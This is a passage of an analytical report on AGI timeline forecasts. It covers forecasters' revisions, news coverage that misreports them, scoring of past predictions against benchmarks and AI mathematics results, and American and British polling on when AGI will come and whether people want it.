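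In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster growth in time horizons. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated predictions that AI research would soon be automated. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed this, that would be a good reason for doubt, so the fact that some do must count for something. This reasoning is sound but supports only a tiny revision, because it was almost certain in advance that some researchers would make this prediction.

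In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has coding fully automated early in 2027, about 21 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months, until December 2027. They later raised the estimate to 75%, which gives August 2027. They expected the real date to be later than these calculations imply, because growth in computing power and staff should slow.

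By August the medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for regulation would get an earlier date from that assumption alone. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had meanwhile cut his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23% and moved his most likely year from 2027 to 2028. Both changes are consistent with an earlier date for automated coding, because the model now allowed for training time, which made a very fast jump from automated coding to TED-AI less likely.

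The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic in November. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

thezvi agrees with the direction of this revision but thinks that it came months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for some time. thezvi adds that a document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters who ignored all this did make a foreseeable revision. But companies gain from a reputation for fast progress and METR doesn't, so its report was real news even to people who had heard the companies' claims. thezvi also worries that some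 people are now overreacting, and gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a bit less than a 50% chance.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. That analysis may be the next big piece of evidence. Anyone who already expects it to make their predicted date earlier should move the date now.

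Some recent evidence supports later dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so the two findings may both be correct, and a forecaster who considers only one will revise their date too much.

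### Hassabis, Patel and Erdil

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave much less explanation for his change. In May 2026 he told Axios that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, as NDTV reported. In January he had said five to ten years, so the middle of his range had moved more than three years earlier. He said the reason was that AI agents were now really working and would be even more useful in a year. But in January, in the remarks that Marcus transcribed, he had called AI "nowhere near" the creativity he required and well short in robotics. Better software agents are little evidence of progress on either, so a looser definition of AGI explains the new date at least as well as new evidence does.

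Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has explained at length why he revised his date. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. If asked in early 2026, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

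Part of his evidence is how AI companies use their own models. Over the summer, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing more work to AI, but they don't measure how much better the results are.

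Progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof mostly for the ideas it brings, because they want to understand. AI companies want cheaper training or smarter models, and they can test each idea by experiment without a theory of why it works.

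This is a good argument that AI will greatly speed up AI research. It is weaker support for the prediction that AI will have expert ability in every field by 2030, because that also requires the improved research to produce systems that learn well where answers are hard to check. Patel still has doubts about that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, and he still rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He has changed his estimate of how soon automated research will produce something better.

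Patel's revision and the AI Futures Project's aren't independent evidence. Both rely on the METR report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay.

Erdil has seen the same news and still gives 2040 as his median for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's odds are therefore about 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are better than 1 to 1, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would bring Erdil to about even odds. By this measure the two are closer than their dates suggest, and they agreed in the debate that the difference wasn't huge. Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He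 expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### How other forecasters moved

FutureSearch compares people who have published at least two precise forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier, although Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Mechanize, was an exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

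The changes of direction are mildly reassuring, because the forecasters are not just repeating one mistake. But they read the same reports, and often each other's work, so a dozen revisions in the same month may reflect a single piece of news. The tracker also has limits. Its author chose the forecasters partly for their track records, admits that the shared definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely, and rounds every forecast to one of four dates.

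A larger panel revised its forecasts much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel the same question in summer 2025 (wave one) and spring 2026 (wave eight). The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, not the date of AGI. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

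Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters moved by no more than one level. Slightly more people moved up by more than one level (15%, or roughly 40 people) than down (11%, or roughly 29). These larger changes mostly cancelled out, so the averages rose only a little. The panel's AGI dates may still have changed, because someone who moved AGI from 2036 to 2030 might give much the same answer about AI's impact by 2040.

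### How news reports get revisions wrong

**Some news reports mistake the most likely year for the median.** The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article from January 2026, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 the scenario's "central estimate" and compared it with a new date of 2034. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain, in a note added to *AI 2027* that November, that 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, less than half the seven-year delay that readers would infer from the coverage. The AI Futures Project concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently.

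The text of the Capacity and TechCentral.ie articles gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, and that date almost certainly wasn't Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project says reporters mistook the default display on its website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. The articles also dated autonomous coding to the early 2030s, which fits Lifland's median of early 2032 but not Kokotajlo's of late 2029.

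It wasn't Lifland's median for superintelligence either, because his median for AGI was January 2035 and superintelligence can't come before AGI. The website showed one run of the model with every input at its median value, which can give a very different date from the median of many runs. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is two years, so the single run gives four years. But the chance that both stages are quick is only 36%, and the median of many runs is 12 years.

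**They mistake a change of milestone for a change of forecast.** Capacity's headline is about AGI, but the dates below it are for autonomous coding and superintelligence. The same mistake is easy to make with the later forecasts. Anyone who compares the December 2030 date Kokotajlo gave in January with the November 2027 date he gave in August will think his forecast moved by three years, but the first date is for AGI and the second is for the Automated Coder. His date for the Automated Coder moved by about two years. His own record also mixes milestones. Its November 2020 entry gives a date for a "point of no return", and its November 2023 entry gives one for the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

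News reports can repeat old predictions as if they were new. In a May 2026 report on Hassabis, NDTV wrote that Elon Musk expected AGI even sooner, possibly within two years. But the quotation it used was from 2024, when Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive "next year, within two years". Those two years had already passed, but a reader of the article would have counted them from 2026 and arrived at 2028.

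## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Most predicted dates for AGI can't be scored yet, so anyone deciding which forecasters to trust has to rely on the dates that have already passed and on forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, but in forecasts of nearer milestones over the past two years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

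### AGI dates that have expired

The early failed forecasts came from leading AI experts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is fairer to judge him by his 1967 prediction. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes all three.

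Roboticist Hans Moravec's failed forecast is the most relevant to anyone who extrapolates trends. In 1988 he extended the growth of computing power and concluded that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power grew as he expected, but the abilities didn't follow, because he had underestimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. Modern trend models are vulnerable to the same mistake.

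This record of failure is weaker evidence against AGI forecasts than it looks. Until AGI arrives, every forecast date that has passed was too early, and nobody can yet tell which dates are too late. Even a list of expired dates compiled the day before AGI arrived would contain only failures. A forecast can also be far too early about something that does happen. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

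The Archive also can't show how often forecasters are right, because it collects only errors and predictions that are still open. It has no category for people who expected too little of AI. Some entries are doubtful. For example, the Archive counts a 1996 passage by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expired in 2021, although the quoted passage contains no date.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes as well. By September 2026 it had verdicts on five of its 11 well-known predictions, and only one had come true. Yudkowsky had bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google DeepMind system did. The four misses were:

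- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's, in 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

Musk's is the only one of the five about anything like AGI, and it failed outright.

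Hinton said that the technology would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. The Ledger judges his forecast by whether AI displaced radiologists, and their number in the United States instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice about training, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the software reads scans, because a hospital may keep its radiologists even if the software is better at that one task. Hinton could therefore have been roughly right about the capability and still quite wrong about its economic effects.

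### Benchmarks, task lengths and revenue

Many more forecasts can be checked for nearer milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders had expected. Todd belongs to the LEAP panel and also scores his own forecasts, which were higher than most people's on the first two measures below. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

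| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

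Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores in the nineties until 2030. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of the three, a median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may prove too high.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and something they expected in six months typically took six to 18. This is compatible with the Ledger's harsh verdicts on Amodei and Altman, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but a small error to Todd. Applying the same correction to AGI, and so turning a leader's "three years" into three to nine, would be risky because Todd tested the rule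 only on short-range predictions about products and skills. Musk's failed date shows that leaders can be further off on bigger claims.

The ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks soonest, with a median forecast of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

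(The Mythos result is more than twice the 70 minutes that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra, a later model from another company. Either Astra is less reliable or the two figures come from different tests. With a doubling every four months, starting from the Mythos figure would make a date based on time horizons five to six months earlier.)

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding another two points each year gives 10% after three more years, but doubling each year gives 32%. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected them at the end of 2025.

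Todd has an interest in showing that the doubters were too slow, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But other sources confirm several of his outcomes. For example, Epoch AI gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. A bigger limitation is that the misses aren't independent. AI companies found that they could train models very effectively on problems with checkable answers, which raised scores in mathematics and programming together, so two large errors on those benchmarks may amount to one surprise.

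Epoch AI's own comparison, made with the AI Futures Project and the group AI Digest, shows that some people did expect roughly the right pace. It covers 421 forecasters, half of whom thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were these:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
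| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI concluded that neither a misread question nor an outdated starting figure could explain the whole error. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. The forecasters also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry.

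On one-year benchmark questions, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate overall than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results therefore gave no indication of whose AGI date was better.

Forecasters were underestimating progress on benchmarks before the current boom. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, studied an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that participants had made the same mistake. They had also overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

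### The mathematics forecast

The largest known error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented its proof on September 8, 2026, 21 months after the survey, settling a question open for about 90 years.

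A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups expressed full confidence in the proof the day after it was published. The MIT researcher Andrew Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified the proof on his own computer (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

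An event in 2026 doesn't by itself refute a median of 2054, because half of the probability lay before 2054. If the chance had been the same every year, a median 30 years away would imply a chance of about 4.5% in the first two years. Todd gave 7% for a solution by the end of 2027. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, a 7% forecast scores -284 points if the event happens, while a 93% forecast scores 90. Most forecasters were therefore very surprised, but even people with sensible probabilities should occasionally be this surprised.

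The researchers' answers were odd even before the proofs appeared. In the same survey, they put HLMI at 2042, so they expected machines to outdo mathematicians at all their work 12 years before solving a famous problem. Both dates could be right, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail on a problem that had defeated them all, but 12 years is a long time for such machines to be stuck. The mathematics date had also moved in the wrong direction, from 2050 in the 2023 survey to 2054. The researchers had probably not thought carefully about how the milestones relate.

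Later forecasts were more accurate but still underestimated the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had forecast. For a solution to count, the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result, so the median date includes some time for peer review.

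Mathematicians' forecasts were not reliably better than other people's. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, told a worried student in early 2026 that the field was "quite 'safe'". Terence Tao, another medallist, did much better on one question than on another. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle some high-profile ones. In October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 open problems. That same month, Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it a few weeks later.

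These results show less about autonomy than about problem-solving. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge steered Claude after years of preparation, and he has not released his prompts. OpenAI's 372 solutions came from about 4,000 problems it posed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so the success rate was about 9%. The company has not published the failures, which would show what its system can't do. Even so, 9% is a very high rate for problems that had often defeated experts for decades, and the average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In mid-2025, the headline news was that AI had matched the best high-school students.

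### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that real events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many people had thought it extreme.

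The average includes misses in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Coding uplift lagged well behind the scenario, partly because the group has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers at the starting point. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. Its estimate of a gap of about six months between the leading American and Chinese models looked about right.

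Kokotajlo and his colleagues' biggest error was expecting many more people to care about AI by now. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They later wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who follow it closely, so the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. The reader was right, and the group accepted that outsiders should prefer the measure it had named in advance.

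The group's self-grading is more credible than most because it published its predictions before the events and reports embarrassing misses. But it still decides which predictions count. In August it dropped its older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Another suggestion was to leave public concern out of the estimate, on the grounds that attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is reasonable, but it would also have raised the grade. Nobody can directly observe coding uplift, which is one of the inputs, so the group relies on its own judgement for it.

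Some outsiders who check the grading want a lower figure, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought an earlier estimate of about 65% was too low, given how fast Anthropic's revenue was growing. The commenter refused to go as high as 80% because one of the coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, had become unreliable. OpenAI had warned that it contained flawed tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. A range of 70% to 90% is probably about as precise as anyone can be. A figure in that range is good evidence that the scenario was not absurd, but much weaker evidence for its later chapters, in which automated research transforms everything within months.

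### From errors about speed to a date for AGI

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but not its effects on the economy as a whole. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This is consistent with the surprising growth in AI revenue, because $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output. The correct GDP forecast is at most weak evidence for late AGI dates, because people who expected AGI in 2030 also thought the economy would look normal in 2026.

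Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster believed AGI was ten steps away and that AI took one step a year, so AGI would arrive in 2034. By 2026 AI has taken four steps instead of two. If six remain and AI keeps taking two a year, AGI arrives in 2029. But the forecaster may also learn that a system can master olympiad problems and still be unable to run a shop, and decide that 16 steps remain. At two steps a year, the forecast is 2034 again. The benchmarks measure how many steps AI has taken, but no result so far has established how many remain.

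The sceptics' strongest argument starts from that gap. Moravec extrapolated correctly and still got the date wrong. Recent progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and even there the scores overstate the models' ability. The same commenter cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged the work. On this view, forecasters have underestimated how well AI would score but not how useful it would be, and the date of AGI depends on usefulness.

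The reply is strongest on mathematics. Nobody could have leaked the answer to an unsolved problem, and researchers had named such problems as a distant milestone long before AI companies could optimise for them. Sceptics have made failed predictions too. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In 2023 Jessica Taylor guessed that in 2025 AI would probably still fail on word puzzles that people find easy, such as writing 20 words with an exact pattern of repetitions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that this guess was false and had underestimated reasoning models.

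Strict grading by maintainers also matters less for the date than it first appears. It cuts the horizon from 50 minutes to 8, which is about 2.6 doublings, or less than 11 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The delay to AGI would be much longer only if this discount grows as tasks get longer, which is quite possible, since long projects contain more that no automatic test can catch. It would therefore be most useful to measure next how the discount changes from one model to the next. The errors in past benchmark forecasts are a good reason to bring an AGI date forward if the discount is shrinking. If it is growing, they justify changing little except the forecast for the next benchmark.

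## Asking the public about AGI itself

In autumn 2025, about half of American adults expected AI to match human experts within two years, but only about one in six wanted companies to develop such AI through normal business processes or faster. Most respondents in other American and British polls are also wary of AGI. But the percentages depend heavily on how pollsters describe AGI and which alternatives they offer.

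### When people expect it

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The firm explained its terms first. "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, meant autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as running a research project, treating patients and drafting contracts. "Superhuman AI", or superintelligence, meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

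*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is the Future of Life Institute's summary of its own survey. It reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, or by autumn 2027, and that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years.

Respondents chose from a list: already exists, 1–2 years, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20, more than 20, never, or not sure. Excluding "never" and "not sure", three of the six answers fall within five years, so people choosing among the six at random would pick one of those three half the time. This makes the superhuman figure weak evidence of a considered view. The expert-level figure is somewhat stronger evidence, since random choices would put only a third of people within two years (assuming the 49% includes those who said it already exists). But respondents had also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic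 and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, which may have made an early date seem natural.

Two years earlier, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey had produced similarly early dates without defining any of its terms. It asked Americans to guess "how many years from now" the first artificial general intelligence would be created, and asked the same about human-level AI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives medians of two, five and five years, respectively, although the post also calls these figures the most common answers.

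But 34% of respondents thought that AGI already existed in 2023. If their answers count as zero years, only another 16% of the sample had to expect AGI within two years for the median to be two years. About three quarters of the people who thought AGI didn't exist yet could have expected it later than that, or never. And 24% of respondents thought that superintelligence already existed, so they can't have taken the word to mean a machine better than the best people at virtually everything.

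They may have been comparing AI with an ordinary person. In July 2026, 33% of American adult citizens thought AI could think better than the average person, 25% thought it was about the same, and 29% thought it was worse, according to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*. People rated AI well above humans at factual questions but below them at questions that need creativity. Anyone who takes "human-level" to mean the level of an average person could reasonably say it has arrived.

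Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, report that half of British adults held a very different standard, thinking no AI could match human intelligence unless it could feel emotions. The researchers asked when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to reach that level, and people answered by decade. About 47% expected it by the end of the 2030s, and 20% thought it had already happened. In the American survey a year later, which offered shorter intervals, roughly the same share expected expert-level AI within two years. Nationality and a year of progress may explain some of that difference, but the answer options probably explain much of it.

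The public looks much more cautious when it forecasts a specific skill. For example, LEAP's public sample didn't expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Yet the same people didn't expect slow progress in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, which is one doubling in about eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 more doublings, for which the public allowed another 11 years. The experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, but only to one doubling every three years or so. The public's 2037 date therefore looks more like a general feeling that reliable AI workers are a long way off than a projection from the current trend.

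The public doesn't always give the later date, either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts'. But the public expects AI to be less important overall. Its average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for the experts, and had hardly changed in nine months.

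Differences in the abilities described can explain part of the gap between the early and late dates. Someone can consistently believe that AI already thinks as well as the average person and that it won't reliably complete an eight-hour programming task until 2037, because the average person can't complete one. But Bryson Gillette's description of expert-level AI included writing sophisticated software for critical infrastructure, which is presumably harder than an eight-hour task, and half the sample expected such an AI by autumn 2027. The rest of the gap probably arises because LEAP panellists take part in forecasting surveys and give a year, whereas Bryson Gillette's respondents picked an interval from a list.

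A forecaster can learn little from these dates about when AGI will arrive. The early dates mostly reflect what people think AI can already do, and the late one concerns a single skill.

### Whether people want it

Bryson Gillette also asked how each kind of AI should be developed. The table combines its figures with those of the Future of Life Institute.

| Preferred approach | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
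|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| In between (labelled "ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The best-known result is that 64% want superhuman AI to wait until it is proven safe. That figure is the sum of the first two rows, and almost half of those people don't want superhuman AI even if it is proven safe.

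The last row also needs a correction. In Bryson Gillette's executive summary, just under one in ten respondents were ready to see expert-level AI developed, but in its detailed results the share is 17%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the shares among people with high, moderate and low knowledge of AI were 18%, 16% and 21%, and no average of those can be below 16%.

Only 5% wanted either technology developed "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute treats this as the level of support for the status quo, which it describes as fast, unregulated development. But another answer, developing AI "through normal business processes", also fairly describes what companies do now. Counting the people who chose it roughly triples support for the status quo, though they are still a small minority.

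People rated each policy separately, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% supported both. The two are compatible if the pause comes first, but the overlap suggests that many people were expressing a wish for caution rather than choosing between policies.

Of the respondents, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and majorities said the same of the other listed benefits. Between 59% and 64% considered each of the six listed risks, such as mass unemployment or systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, a good reason not to develop it. Respondents were less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI. The most popular benefit was solving all major scientific challenges, which 67% considered a good reason to build it,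 about the same as the 66% who accepted possible human extinction as a reason not to.

Twenty-three percent of respondents rated extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some may have thought it too unlikely to matter. Others probably chose "bad" to mean that extinction itself would be bad, in which case the survey understates concern about the risks.

People who did better on a quiz about current AI capabilities were more cautious. Of the highest scorers, 71% thought expert-level AI should wait for proof of safety or never be developed, compared with 45% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz covered whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard about AI's worrying behavior. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and people who used AI daily, were overrepresented among supporters of development.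 The survey therefore can't show that the public would turn against AGI if it understood AI better.

### Earlier polls

GovAI (2019), then a research centre at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and found mixed support for developing AI in general. The more one-sided results about superhuman AI date from 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Vox reported that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The pollsters also presented five versions of the argument that America should get there before China, and a majority rejected each one. For example, 67% wanted limits on how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might fall behind, and 14% disagreed.

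British answers to a similar trade-off were much closer. Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. Responsible development led by only 43% to 39%. The American question was about restricting powerful models and the British one about developing new systems, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat either result as a settled view of the race with China.

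The AIMS survey found 63% support for banning AGI that is smarter than humans. About 70% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, and 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. The Sentience Institute suggests that such answers could reflect a general sense that advanced AI is risky, or a preference for keeping things as they are. Some of the opposition to AGI may therefore be opposition to futuristic technology in general.

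British respondents nevertheless distinguished clearly between levels of AI. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults how comfortable they were with each.

| AI compared with the average person | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 47% | 38% |
| Equally intelligent | 37% | 50% |
| More intelligent | 26% | 60% |

In the same poll, 43% thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Half expected it to be good for businesses, while 57% expected it to be bad for workers. These results fit strong derived demand for AGI, since people can imagine employers wanting it while hoping not to encounter it in their own jobs.

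Later British polls asked about superintelligence more directly. Dupont and colleagues found in 2024 that only 21% thought trying to create it was a good idea, and that 40% had not known leading AI companies were trying to. In early 2025, 60% of 2,344 adults favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*.

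Opposition to superhuman AI doesn't extend to AI research as a whole. In the 2024 British survey, only 17% wanted to ban new AI research immediately, and 40% called that a bad idea.

### Polls from 2026

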